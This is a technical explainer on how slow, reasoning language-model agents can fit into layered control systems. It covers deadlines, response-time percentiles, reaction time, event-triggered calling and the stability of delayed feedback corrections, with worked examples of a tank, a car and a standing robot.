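# Choosing a safe control timescale for language-model agents

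## Control loops, their speeds and the places a language model can occupy

A control system keeps a machine or an industrial process close to a desired state by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a robot, a car, a chemical reactor or an office building. A large plant has layers of controllers working at once. The lowest layer corrects motors and valves, in some machines more than a thousand times a second, while the highest revises production schedules every few weeks. Researchers have recently begun adding large language models to these layers to plan for robots, choose targets for industrial equipment and occasionally drive the equipment directly. A language model that reasons before it answers may need many seconds for one decision, and the plant keeps running in the meantime. Choosing a safe control timescale for such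 a model means deciding which layer it can occupy without its slowness or mistakes causing harm.

### Feedback in an ordinary car

Cruise control has all the basic parts of a control loop. The driver picks a speed, which becomes the setpoint, the value the controller has to hold. The controller measures the car's speed, compares it with the setpoint and opens or closes the throttle. This changes the speed, which the controller measures again, forming a feedback loop. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a companion page to a textbook on feedback systems, dates the first commercial version to 1958, when it was an option on the Chrysler Imperial.

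A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that pushes the plant off its setpoint. For a car, the main disturbance is the changing slope of the road (Murray and Åström, *Cruise control*, 2019). The controller needs no map of the hills because it adds fuel when the speed drops. It doesn't need a detailed model of the car either. In the Caltech example, the car reaches a new set speed within about five seconds even when its mass varies by a factor of three, as it might with passengers or a trailer.

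Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as actively using a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances and keep its outputs close to their setpoints. Feedforward is an alternative to feedback in which the controller measures the disturbance itself and acts before the output moves. Skogestad points out that only feedback can stabilise an unstable process, and that it generally tolerates errors in the plant model much better than feedforward does.

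Feedback depends on fresh measurements. If a car's cruise controller received each speed reading ten seconds late, the car would start down the far side of a hill with the throttle still open for the climb, and the controller would correct the excess speed ten seconds late as well. With enough delay, the corrections themselves drive the car away from its setpoint.

Two kinds of controller do most of the work in practice. The PID controller takes the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and adds up three terms:

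*u* = *K*<sub>P</sub> *e* + *K*<sub>I</sub> ∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>D</sub> d*e*/d*t*

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated past error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The integral term removes the lasting shortfall in speed that a long hill would otherwise cause. The Caltech cruise controller uses only the proportional and integral terms. Each update takes a few multiplications and additions, so a cheap chip can run updates at a very high rate.

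Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict its behavior. At each step, it searches for the sequence of future inputs that minimizes an objective function over a fixed horizon, subject to stated limits. It applies only the first input, then measures again and repeats the search. MPC can adjust the inputs before the plant reaches a limit, but it requires more computation and a model that somebody has to build and maintain.

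### Why engineers stack the loops

Engineers divide the control of a chemical plant into layers that run at different speeds, and each layer sends its decisions down as setpoints for the layer below. They do this because a normal-sized plant may have thousands of measurements and loops, and simple controllers that handle a few variables each are much easier to model and tune. One large controller could in principle do everything, but in an article for Control Global (2011), the chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad judged it safe to assume that no normal-sized chemical plant would ever run that way.

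Robots and aircraft follow the same pattern. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe three layers, with decision making at the top, trajectory planning in the middle and feedback control at the bottom. The bottom layer runs on the motor controllers at more than 1,000 cycles a second, which leaves time only for simple calculations. Engineers can use as much computation as they like to design this controller beforehand, but the version that runs on the machine has to be, in the paper's words, "simple, fast, and rigid".

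The table combines these robot figures with the chemical-plant hierarchy from Control Global. The first row, protection, has no regular period because a shutdown system acts only when it detects a dangerous reading. PTQ's *Revamps 2025* (2025), from a trade magazine for refiners, gives response times of tenths of a second to several seconds or more for the sensors, logic and valves in such systems.

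| Layer | Typical period | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | None; parts respond in tenths of a second to several seconds or more | Whether to shut equipment down |
| Motor control | Under a millisecond | The drive to each motor |
| Valve control (regulatory) | Seconds | Valve positions that hold flows, levels, pressures and temperatures |
| Supervision | Minutes | Setpoints and modes for the regulatory loops |
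| Local optimisation | An hour | The most economical targets for one part of the plant |
| Site-wide optimisation | A day | Targets across the whole site |
| Scheduling | Weeks | What to produce, and when |

The motor and valve rows list the inner loops, the fast controllers that measure the plant and correct it continuously. Most of these use PID. MPC usually sits one level up, in the supervisory layer, which chooses setpoints, limits or modes for the loops beneath it.

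Neighbouring layers have to differ enough in speed. Engineers express a loop's speed by its time constant, roughly the time it needs to close 63% of the gap to a new setpoint. After four time constants it has closed 98%. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore that timescale separation, the ratio between the speeds of two adjacent layers, should be at least 4 and preferably 10. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interact and resonate, and control gets worse even when nothing has gone wrong.

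A slow language model can still occupy an upper layer, because upper layers are supposed to be slow. A much faster model could even cause trouble. If it revised the cruise control's set speed every second, the car, which needs about five seconds to respond, would never settle.

### What a deliberative agent does before it answers

A deliberative agent is a language model that generates reasoning, and may call tools, before it gives a decision. Software first turns the plant's measurements into text and adds the goal and instructions. From this prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) writes this procedure as if it were a control law that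 takes the plant's state as input and ends by translating the generated tokens into actions.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model generally has to produce them in order, and the time grows with their number. The response time, from taking the measurement to having a usable decision, is roughly:

response time ≈ time to read the prompt + (number of tokens × time per token) + tool calls + network travel

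A model that produces 100 tokens a second takes a tenth of a second to output a bare setpoint of ten tokens. Reasoning for 3,000 tokens first adds thirty seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 900 metres. The setpoint is then based on a measurement more than thirty seconds old.

Asking the model for more options also lengthens the wait. In one scheme that Nosrati and colleagues describe, a language model supplies candidate plans for an MPC-style controller. The prompt contains the equations for a mass on a spring and a request for *K* different sequences of *H* forces. A simulator scores the sequences, the best one goes to the plant, and the cycle repeats. The model has to write *K* × *H* numbers before the plant receives any force, whereas a PID controller would need three multiplications.

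A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is built on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and it outputs motions for a robot or a vehicle. RT-2, a robot model from Google, is the standard example. A basic VLA doesn't write out its reasoning. Its movement commands are short and nearly equal in length, so it can answer sooner and more regularly than a model that first writes several paragraphs. A VLA that does write out its reasoning before each movement takes time to generate each token, so for timing purposes it belongs with the deliberative agents.

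### Four roles inside the loop, and one outside it

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in networked and physical systems, Du and Chan (2026) distinguish four places a model can occupy and order them by how tightly the model is coupled to the fast loop. Cruise control can illustrate each one.

- **Interpreter.** The model translates goals, logs or history into a formal goal or an estimate of the plant's state. It might turn "no hurry today, save fuel" into a numerical objective for a conventional controller.
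- **Supervisor.** The model sets the parameters of a conventional controller: setpoints, limits, gains or modes. Here it would choose the set speed and the minimum gap to the car in front.
- **Planner.** The model breaks a task into steps or, where there are several machines, coordinates them. It might divide a journey into stages and decide where to leave the motorway.
- **In-loop policy.** The model issues the control actions itself, in this case the throttle position. Du and Chan put VLAs such as RT-2 here.

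The survey gives the supervisor a compact mathematical form. At time *t*<sub>k</sub> the model delivers a set of parameters θ. Until the next delivery, the fast controller computes its command from the current state *x* and those fixed parameters:

*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*); θ(*t*<sub>k</sub>))

The state in this expression is always current, and only θ is old. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the previous θ. An in-loop policy has no such fallback, because the late or missing output is the command itself.

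Du and Chan mainly argue that guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. An engineer can prove things about a PID loop whose setpoint stays within known bounds, but Du and Chan find essentially no formal guarantee for RT-2. Their argument concerns what people can currently prove, not how many accidents occur.

Engineers can also use a language model only at design time, before the plant starts. The model writes a controller, engineers or verification software check it, and only the finished controller runs. Du and Chan's example is LLM4PLC, which generates code for programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run factory equipment. Response time hardly matters here, so a model could spend an hour writing a PID controller that then runs a thousand times a second.

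Checking the model's design in simulation matters. Nosrati and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the equation of a simple plant and asked for a PID controller with a rise time under one second and an overshoot of less than 20%. (Overshoot is how far the output runs past its new setpoint before coming back.) With the three gains the model returned, the simulated output rose in under a second but overshot by approximately 20%, right at the limit it was meant to stay below. A designer who sees this result can reject the gains without risk to any equipment. Nosrati and colleagues consider language models still unreliable for practical control design, though promising for tedious work such as tuning. They also describe an online version, in which the model keeps adjusting the gains while the plant runs. The model's response time matters again there because it is back in the supervisor's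 role.

### The claim that language models belong at seconds and minutes

Du and Chan conclude that language models take too long to answer to be used for millisecond feedback, which limits them to a scale of seconds to minutes. They cite an earlier survey for this claim and give two practical reasons for it. Cloud-hosted models add transmission delay, and the onboard computers in vehicles and robots are often too small to run a large model.

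This claim is plausible for deliberative agents but too strong as a general limit on language models. The survey's own classification has a sub-second class, between "seconds–minutes" and the infeasible milliseconds, and RT-2 falls in that class. The claim can therefore only be about models that write before they act, and even for those the boundary will shift as models get smaller and hardware gets faster. Du and Chan concede this about the supervisory role, which they think reflects what can be proved today rather than a fundamental barrier. Better chips can make a model fast enough for the inner loop, but Du and Chan think moving it closer would also take a quick, certified safety filter that can override it and a known bound on its errors.

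A language model in a fast role can still control a slow plant. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports experiments on a physical greenhouse in which a language model produced the actuator commands itself, each with a short rationale. This makes the model an in-loop policy, the tightest coupling on the list. Du and Chan, who discuss the greenhouse work, regard such direct control as suitable only rarely, for slow plants that tolerate the delay. Thirty seconds of reasoning, during which a car could travel 900 metres, may make little difference to the air in a greenhouse.

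A range of seconds to minutes therefore indicates how long the model takes, but doesn't establish whether a particular plant can tolerate that delay. Direct evidence is also thin. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes systematic evaluation of language models as closed-loop controllers as still limited. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test on each plant. It remains to determine which layer a deliberative agent can safely occupy, and what that requires of the plant, the agent and the controllers beneath it.

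## Comparing the deadline of a process with the response time of the agent

An agent can take thirty seconds to reason when it controls a greenhouse, but not when it drives a car in traffic. In less obvious cases, an engineer has to compare the deadline with the agent's reaction time. The deadline is the latest time after an event at which a corrective decision can take effect and still prevent harm. The reaction time runs from the event to the agent's first action that takes the event into account. If the longest reaction time exceeds the deadline, a faster controller has to be responsible for handling that event.

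### How much time the plant allows

When a quantity moves steadily towards a limit, the time available is the distance left divided by the speed of approach. Suppose a tank is 50% full and its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute towards 90%, where a shutdown system trips the pumps. The level has 40 points left to rise, so 20 minutes remain. A car that is 45 metres behind a slower one and closing at 15 metres a second has 3 seconds before it hits.

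Both figures overstate the time available for deciding, because the correction takes time too. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², it needs 2 seconds and 15 metres of the gap to lose its closing speed. It therefore has to start braking within 2 seconds, before it uses up the other 30 metres. If the tank's valve takes a minute to close, 19 of the 20 minutes are left for deciding.

The calculation should use the highest speed that a plausible fault could cause. If a second inlet valve could stick open and double the inflow, the deadline is 10 minutes, no matter how slowly the tank's level is rising today.

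A standing robot has no constant speed of approach, because it falls faster the further it leans. Engineers often approximate it as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankle. For a small lean *θ*, a weight at height *l* and gravity *g*, the motion follows

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*g*/*l*) *θ*

The growing part of the solution is *θ*(*t*) = *θ*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup>, where *τ* = √(*l*/*g*). With the weight at 0.9 metres, *τ* is 0.30 seconds, so an uncorrected error multiplies by e, about 2.72, every 0.30 seconds. The time until the lean reaches a limit *θ*<sub>max</sub> is

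*t* = *τ* ln(*θ*<sub>max</sub>/*θ*<sub>0</sub>)

A lean of 1 degree grows to 10 degrees in 0.70 seconds. Reducing the initial lean to 0.1 degrees adds only another 0.70 seconds.

IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, defines process safety time as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval in nearly the same way, as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event when no safety mechanism acts. Both intervals start at the fault, before any alarm has sounded, so detection, decision and physical correction must all fit between the fault and the hazardous event.

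Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open when the level is 50%. The process safety time is the 25 minutes until the tank overflows at 100%. The shutdown system trips at 90%, which leaves it the last five minutes to prevent the overflow. The agent is meant to make that trip unnecessary, so it has only the 20 minutes before the level reaches 90%.

Hold time is how long the plant stays safe if the agent sends nothing new. It depends on the plant, the inner loops and the last command. A tank with a working level controller may stay safe for many hours on an old setpoint. With plain cruise control, the car in the example has a hold time of only 2 seconds, because it would keep its set speed until it hit the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control also measures the gap and slows the car by itself, so the same car can go much longer without a new decision. Engineers can therefore lengthen the hold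 time by giving the inner loops more to do, without changing the language model.

The hold time has to cover the longest gap between consecutive answers. If calls start every 60 seconds and take between 5 and 40 seconds each, a 5-second call followed by a 40-second one leaves a gap of 95 seconds between answers. If one call between them is lost, the gap grows to 155 seconds.

### What makes up the agent's response time

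Taking a measurement can use up part of the response time before the agent sends a request to the model. A pressure reading takes milliseconds, but a gas chromatograph may need several minutes to analyse a sample. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted models, lists queueing and the provider's batching of requests as sources of delay in addition to the prompt, the tokens and the network. The customer controls little besides the length of the prompt and the output.

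Language models take noticeably longer to start replying when the prompt is long. The research organisation Epoch AI timed how long 2026 models took to begin a one-word reply. For GPT-6 Sol, the fitted time was 1.32 seconds with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds with 850,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time rose steadily by 0.13 seconds for each additional 10,000 tokens. If the software sends the agent the whole plant log at every call, the agent gets slower as the log grows during the shift.

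Models usually take longer to reason than to read their input. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, reports the time to the first answer token in its *Comparison of Models*, including any time the model spends thinking first. The table shows this time for two models at each reasoning setting, taken from the company's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*. The score is the company's combined index of ten tests, mostly of office work, coding and science.

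| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, wait | GPT-6 Astra, score | Claude Sonnet 5, wait | Claude Sonnet 5, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 46 | 1.8 s | 24 |
| Medium | 6.3 s | 50 | 2.5 s | 28 |
| High | 73 s | 51 | 8.5 s | 32 |
| Extra high | 206 s | 52 | 23 s | 34 |
| Maximum | 352 s | 53 | 150 s | 38 |

Going from medium to maximum effort multiplies GPT-6 Astra's wait by 56 and raises its score by three points. Claude Sonnet 5's score rises by ten points, while its wait grows by a similar factor. The effort setting can therefore move an agent from one layer of the control hierarchy to another, although these scores don't measure how well either model would choose a setpoint. At roughly 50 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra takes about ten seconds to write a 500-token explanation, so the prompt should ask for the setpoint before the explanation.

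After each tool call, the model has to read the result and generate more tokens. Software also has to check that the answer is valid, for instance that it contains a number within the permitted range, and may have to repeat the whole call if it isn't.

Retries can account for most of the worst-case response time. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests how well language models keep a decision up to date. Its software abandons a request after 20 seconds and makes up to five attempts, with pauses of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds before the last three. These settings are ordinary, and GPT-6 Astra's median reply took 2.35 seconds, but if all five attempts had timed out, the software would have waited 103.5 seconds before giving up.

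### Why the slowest calls matter more than the median

An agent that gets a call every minute handles 1,440 calls a day. If its designers plan around the median response time, about 720 of those calls will take longer than planned. Using the 95th percentile, the time that 95% of calls stay under, reduces that number to about 72. Any of these slow calls could coincide with an event that needs a decision.

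Averages also hide problems that particularly affect reasoning models. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of how servers schedule language-model requests, points out that small slowdowns per token add up over a long output, and that a server which prioritises short requests can leave others waiting far too long. Deliberative agents are prone to both problems because they produce long outputs.

Lin and Wang published some of the most recent figures that include slow calls. Between late September and early October 2026, they sent 1,440 requests to each of several models. Each prompt had about 3,000 tokens, and the median output had fewer than 150.

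| Model and setting | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 2.35 s | 3.67 s | 7.50 s |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 2.13 s | 3.25 s | 10.71 s |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.36 s | 1.82 s | 8.58 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 1.31 s | 1.78 s | 9.99 s |

Turning off reasoning cut Terra's median response time by about a third, but the slowest call still took more than eight seconds. Something other than reasoning must cause many of the worst delays. Epoch AI saw similar noise in its own timings and suspects that queueing and routing at the provider cause it.

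These figures are optimistic for a deliberative agent. GPT-6 Astra reasoned in only 80 of its 1,440 replies, so its row mostly reflects short, direct answers. The 1,440 calls also amount to only one day of operation at one call a minute, so the slowest of them is a poor guide to the slowest call in a year.

Running the model on a company's own computers removes the provider's queue but doesn't eliminate slow calls. In one condition tested for *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026), the first token took 0.52 seconds at the median and 12.5 seconds at the 95th percentile, 24 times as long. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reports a comparable spread for three small models with prompts of 32,000 tokens, but doesn't establish the cause. Their medians were about 0.09 to 0.75 seconds, and their 99th percentiles were 6.1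 to 8.7 seconds.

A narrow spread doesn't necessarily mean that responses are fast. When the first of these studies overloaded a server with long prompts, the 95th percentile was only 2.2 times the median, because every request was stuck in the same queue and the median itself had risen to 63.3 seconds.

Slow calls may also be more likely during a fault. A malfunctioning plant produces more alarms, which lengthen the prompt, and an unfamiliar situation gives the model more to reason about. An engineer who measures response times only during normal operation could miss both effects. The time to compare with a deadline is either the slowest credible response time under fault conditions or the timeout after which a fallback controller takes over.

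### From response time to reaction time

An agent with a response time of 40 seconds can take much longer than that to react, because it may first have to wait for its next call. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *FASTER* for robots whose VLA models predict a short run of movements at a time, and the same reasoning applies to any agent that works on a schedule.

Let *L* be the response time and *T* the interval between the starts of two calls. The inner loops keep running while the model works, so calls overlap with execution. If an event happens just before a measurement, that measurement captures it, and the new decision arrives after *L*. If the event happens just after the measurement, the call in progress contains no trace of it. The event then has to wait almost *T* for the next measurement, and that call takes another *L*. So

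*L* ≤ reaction time ≤ *L* + *T*

If events are equally likely at any moment, the reaction time is uniformly distributed between these limits, with an average of *L* + *T*/2.

In the stop-and-wait case, the machine carries out its commands for a time *E*, stops, and stays still until the next answer arrives. The interval between calls is now *L* + *E*, which gives

*L* ≤ reaction time ≤ 2*L* + *E*

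and an average of 1.5*L* + 0.5*E*. Lu and colleagues note that switching from stop-and-wait to overlapping calls therefore shortens the average reaction by only half a response time. The bigger benefit is that the machine no longer has to pause.

Lu and colleagues treat *L* as constant. An agent's response time varies, so the upper limit must be calculated using the slowest response. With calls every 60 seconds and a slowest response of 40 seconds, the worst reaction time is 100 seconds. A stop-and-wait agent that acts for 60 seconds between calls could take 140 seconds to react.

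Of the three plants, only the tank can tolerate this response time. The car needs a decision 50 times sooner, and the robot would fall within the first second or so. Even if the tank lost 17 calls in a row, and the 18th went out after 18 minutes and took 40 seconds to answer, the valve would still have a minute to close before the level reached 90%.

If each call has to finish before the next one starts, *T* can't be shorter than *L*, so calling more often can't reduce the worst reaction time below 2*L*. An agent called back to back would need to answer within one second every time to protect the car. GPT-6 Astra's slowest response in Lin and Wang's sample gives a worst reaction time of 15 seconds, and even its median response gives 4.7 seconds.

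Sending calls in parallel avoids this restriction. Lin and Wang's software sent a new request every two seconds, whether or not earlier ones had finished, which would reduce the worst case for that model to 9.5 seconds. But no schedule can reduce the worst case below *L*, and the slowest *L* alone is nearly four times the car's deadline.

At the other extreme, a very slow agent could still meet the tank's deadline. GPT-6 Astra typically takes 352 seconds to respond at maximum effort. With back-to-back calls of that length, its longest reaction time would be just under 12 minutes, within the 19 available. But the agent could miss the deadline if its slowest calls take more than nine and a half minutes, and Artificial Analysis' comparison gives only one typical figure per setting. An engineer would have to measure the slow calls before relying on this arrangement. Meeting the deadline also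 isn't sufficient, because delay can make a feedback loop unstable even when the process isn't close to a limit.

### Calling the agent when something happens

A periodic agent wastes most of its calls when little changes, and when something does change, it may not respond until its next scheduled call. Event-triggered calling removes this wait by having fast conventional software monitor the plant and call the agent when a condition is met. If the software checks the plant every *d* seconds and the agent is free, the worst reaction time is *d* + *L*. With a check every second and a slowest response of 40 seconds, that is 41 seconds instead of 100.

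The engineer has to set the trigger early enough for the agent to respond and the valve to close. In the tank example, the agent's slowest response takes 40 seconds and the valve takes another 60 to close. The level could rise by 3.3% in those 100 seconds, so a trigger above 86.7% would be too late even without the one-second check. In practice, the trigger should be much lower, to leave time for a failed call.

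A second event can occur while the agent is still thinking about the first. If the agent has to wait for the current call to finish, its reaction time can approach 2*L* again. The software could instead cancel the call and start again, but a rapid series of alarms might then prevent the agent from ever finishing. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a third option for conversational agents, in which software closes the model's unfinished reasoning, inserts the new observation and lets the model continue. This technique doesn't require changing the model, but a study of conversation can't show that the resulting decisions are safe for a plant.

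The main weakness of event-triggered calling is that someone has to foresee the events. A sensor that drifts slowly, or an unusual combination of readings that are each within their limits, may never trigger a call, although noticing such patterns is one reason for using a language model. A lack of calls can also mean either that all is well or that the trigger has failed. Combining the two methods makes sense, with triggers for foreseeable emergencies and an infrequent periodic call for everything else. The periodic interval then sets the worst reaction time for anything the triggers miss.

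Du and Chan treat the choice of when to call the model as a problem that existing theory on event-triggered control can address. In their formulation, too, successive calls are at least one response time apart, so an event trigger reduces the waiting but can't make the model answer faster.

### Experiments on thinking while the world moves

Most tests of language models pause the world until the model has answered. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that do not pause: crossing a road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances after a fixed number of generated tokens and applies a default move if the agent has not chosen one by then. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

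An agent that used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. Its plans would often have suited an earlier state of the game. In one example, the snake kept moving while the model was generating a plan, and the plan then steered it into a wall.

An agent using DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Cutting off R1's reasoning to make it answer on time gave a score of 0.01 where V3 scored 0.39, mostly because the interrupted model produced no useful move.

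Wen and colleagues then ran both models at once. R1 planned continuously, while V3 had to choose each move on time, using the latest state of the game and whatever R1 had written so far. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same increase in time pressure. The pair also outscored either model alone when the researchers used real time instead of token counts, with a step every six minutes. In the road game, for example, the pair scored 0.88, V3 alone 0.24 and R1 alone 0.12.

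Six minutes per step is slow even for the tank. At the measured speed of 0.047 seconds per token, the strictest setting still allowed more than three minutes per move. Models have become faster since, so the same reasoning would now take less time. The drop from 0.92 to 0.05 shows what happens when reasoning takes longer than the environment allows, but it doesn't identify a timescale at which language models stop working.

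In a follow-up study, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to manage its time. They trained versions of a small 4-billion-parameter model on a road-crossing game and a snake game, then tested them with as few as 50 tokens between updates. The version trained without time pressure lost at least 97% of its reward at the fastest setting.

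The researchers also separated losses caused by inaction from losses caused by a wrong move. In a road-crossing task that none of the models had trained on, with 50 tokens per update, the results were:

| Training | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Gradually increasing time pressure | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

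The fixed limit eliminated late moves, but the model made wrong ones instead. Anyone who tries to meet a deadline only by capping an agent's reasoning will see excellent response times while the decisions get worse. The third method worked better, partly because the model received new observations while it was still reasoning, but the model still moved too late in nearly one game in five. The training also slows the game down at first and then speeds it up, which nobody can do with a physical plant.

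*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested another way to save time, which is to use a smaller or more heavily compressed model. The tests were a simulated stock exchange and the fighting game Street Fighter. The trading test called the model only when the gap between buying and selling prices crossed a threshold. A model with 14 billion parameters took 713 milliseconds to answer and earned 26.5% in a day, while one with 7 billion took 386 milliseconds and lost 7.3%. The exact returns mean little, because the simulation used a single day's prices for two stocks and assumed how much each delay would cost. The ranking is more informative, since the smaller model did worse even though it reached its decisions sooner.

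Speed mattered more in Street Fighter, but answering in under 200 milliseconds brought no further advantage because the game accepts only about five actions a second. The best agent had 3 billion parameters and answered in 195 milliseconds, while a smaller one answered in 142 milliseconds and did worse. In a plant, too, once an agent meets its deadline with a good margin, further speed is worth less than better decisions.

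Lin and Wang's experiment comes closest to the supervisor's role, because the application keeps using the latest answer until a newer one arrives, just as an inner loop keeps its setpoint. They scripted eight scenarios, including an assembly station and a support call, and measured the share of time during which the decision in use was correct. If the right decision changes *K* times over a period *H* and each correct answer arrives *L* late, that share is

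1 − *KL*/*H*

provided *L* is shorter than every stretch between changes. Ignoring time, GPT-6 Astra was right in 99.9% of cases. With new information every two seconds, its decision was correct only 52.1% of the time, almost entirely because answers arrived late. With eight seconds between updates, the figure rose to 87.5%.

The formula is also useful for industrial plants. Suppose the best setpoint changes every ten minutes, and a supervising agent is called every 60 seconds and takes 40 seconds to answer. Its average reaction time is 70 seconds, so the setpoint will be out of date about 12% of the time even if the agent never makes a mistake. That could be acceptable for a setpoint that only affects energy costs.

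As in Wen and colleagues' games, a fast model and a slow one did better together. Perplexity Decider, a quick decision model, scored 63.4% alone, averaged over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds. With GPT-6 Astra correcting it, the pair scored 69.5%, the best result in the study. The rule for combining answers also mattered: in another pair, with updates every second, letting the slow model's late answers replace newer ones from the fast model cut the score from 56.7% to 49.4%, below the fast model's score alone. Every decision should therefore include the time of the measurement it was based on, so that the software can discard an answer older than the one in use.

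Lin and Wang calculated these combinations from separate recordings and did not run the models side by side. Their events also follow a fixed script, whatever the agent decides. In a plant, an outdated setpoint changes the next measurement, and the agent then responds to the results of its own delay.

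## Checking that slow and delayed decisions leave the loop stable

An agent can meet every deadline and still make a plant unsafe. Suppose a fast inner loop holds a heater at its setpoint, and once a minute an agent adjusts that setpoint to keep the finished product at its target temperature. Each one-degree change in the heater's temperature changes the product's temperature by one degree, and the heater settles well within a minute. A new batch of raw material then makes the product 4 degrees too warm. Harm begins only at 20 degrees from the target, so the plant would stay safe if the agent did nothing.

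Each minute, the agent corrects the whole error it sees, using readings that are two minutes old. The product's minute-by-minute error, in degrees, is 4, 4, 4, 0, −4, −8, −8, −4, 4, 12, 16, 12, 0, −16, −28. After fourteen minutes the product is 28 degrees too cold. Each correction was the right size for the reading it used, and none missed a deadline, since the plant had no deadline until the corrections made the error grow.

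### Correcting the same error more than once

The agent in this example lowers the heater by 4 degrees three times in a row because three of its readings date from before the first reduction took effect. When a reading finally shows that the product is too cold, the agent makes the same mistake in the other direction.

Let *e*<sub>n</sub> be the error in period *n*, *d* the age of the data in periods, and *K* the fraction of the observed error that the agent corrects. Then

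*e*<sub>n+1</sub> = *e*<sub>n</sub> − *K* *e*<sub>n−d</sub>

and the error dies out if and only if

0 < *K* < 2 sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1)))

*Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) credits this limit to Levin and May. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − x<sub>n</sub> + Ax<sub>n−k</sub> = 0* gives it in an equivalent cosine form and also credits Kuruklis. A stricter limit applies if the error must return to zero without overshooting. For data at least one period old, Berezansky and Braverman's *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives this stricter limit as *K* ≤ *d*<sup>d</sup>/(*d* + 1)<sup>d+1</sup>.

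| Age of the data, in periods | Stable if *K* is below | No swinging if *K* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A full correction removes the error in one step if the data is fresh, but if the data is one period old, the error cycles through 4, 4, 0, −4, −4 and 0 degrees forever. With the same delay, correcting half the error each period overshoots by 1 degree and then settles. Correcting a quarter shrinks the error without overshoot, starting with 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 degrees.

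The sine limit requires *K* and *d* to stay constant, which can't be guaranteed with a language model. Berezansky and Braverman prove that under the stricter limit, the error still dies out when the age of the data and the fraction corrected vary from one decision to the next. The data must never be more than *d* periods old, and the agent must never correct more than the stricter fraction and must keep making corrections of some size in the right direction.

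For an agent, *d* is the number of its own corrections that a reading does not yet reflect. If an agent starts a call every 60 seconds and takes 40 seconds to answer, each correction has 20 seconds to take effect before the next reading. If the inner loop settles in that time, *d* is zero, and the agent can safely correct the whole error.

Overlapping calls can make the loop unstable. Lin and Wang's software sent a request every two seconds, which shortened the worst reaction time. In a plant whose inner loop settles within two seconds, GPT-6 Astra's median response of 2.35 seconds would leave one correction pending at each new reading, and its slowest response of 7.5 seconds would leave three. Correcting the full error at each reading would put the loop on the edge of instability at the median delay and well past it at the slowest. More frequent calls therefore require smaller corrections,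 unless the software gives the agent a list of its pending corrections.

With that list, the agent can subtract the corrections it has already ordered. In the heater example, this gives the exact present error, so a full correction is safe again. The subtraction is only as accurate as the agent's assumption about the effect of each correction. If the agent assumes that one degree on the heater changes the product by one degree, but the product actually changes by two, the agent underestimates the effect of its pending corrections by half.

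### Delay margin

Many controllers correct continuously instead of once a period. The delay margin of such a loop is the extra delay it can take before it becomes unstable. To calculate it, engineers treat the plant's movements as a mix of slow and fast swings. Each swing enters the loop as an error and produces a correction that normally opposes it. A delay of *τ* seconds shifts the correction by *ωτ* radians for a swing of frequency *ω*, so the same delay disrupts the correction of fast swings much more than slow ones.

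At the crossover frequency, the correction comes back exactly as large as the swing that caused it. The phase margin is the further shift, at that frequency, that would line the correction up with the swing and keep it going forever. *Delay and delay margin*, a page of Laurent Lessard's control course notes, derives

delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

O'Reilly's *Process Control*, a textbook, recommends a phase margin of at least 60 degrees (1.05 radians). With that margin, a loop with a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians a second, where one oscillation takes about a minute, has a delay margin of 10.5 seconds. At 10 radians a second, the delay margin is 0.105 seconds. An agent that takes 3 seconds to answer is well within the slow loop's delay margin, but exceeds the fast loop's by a factor of nearly 30.

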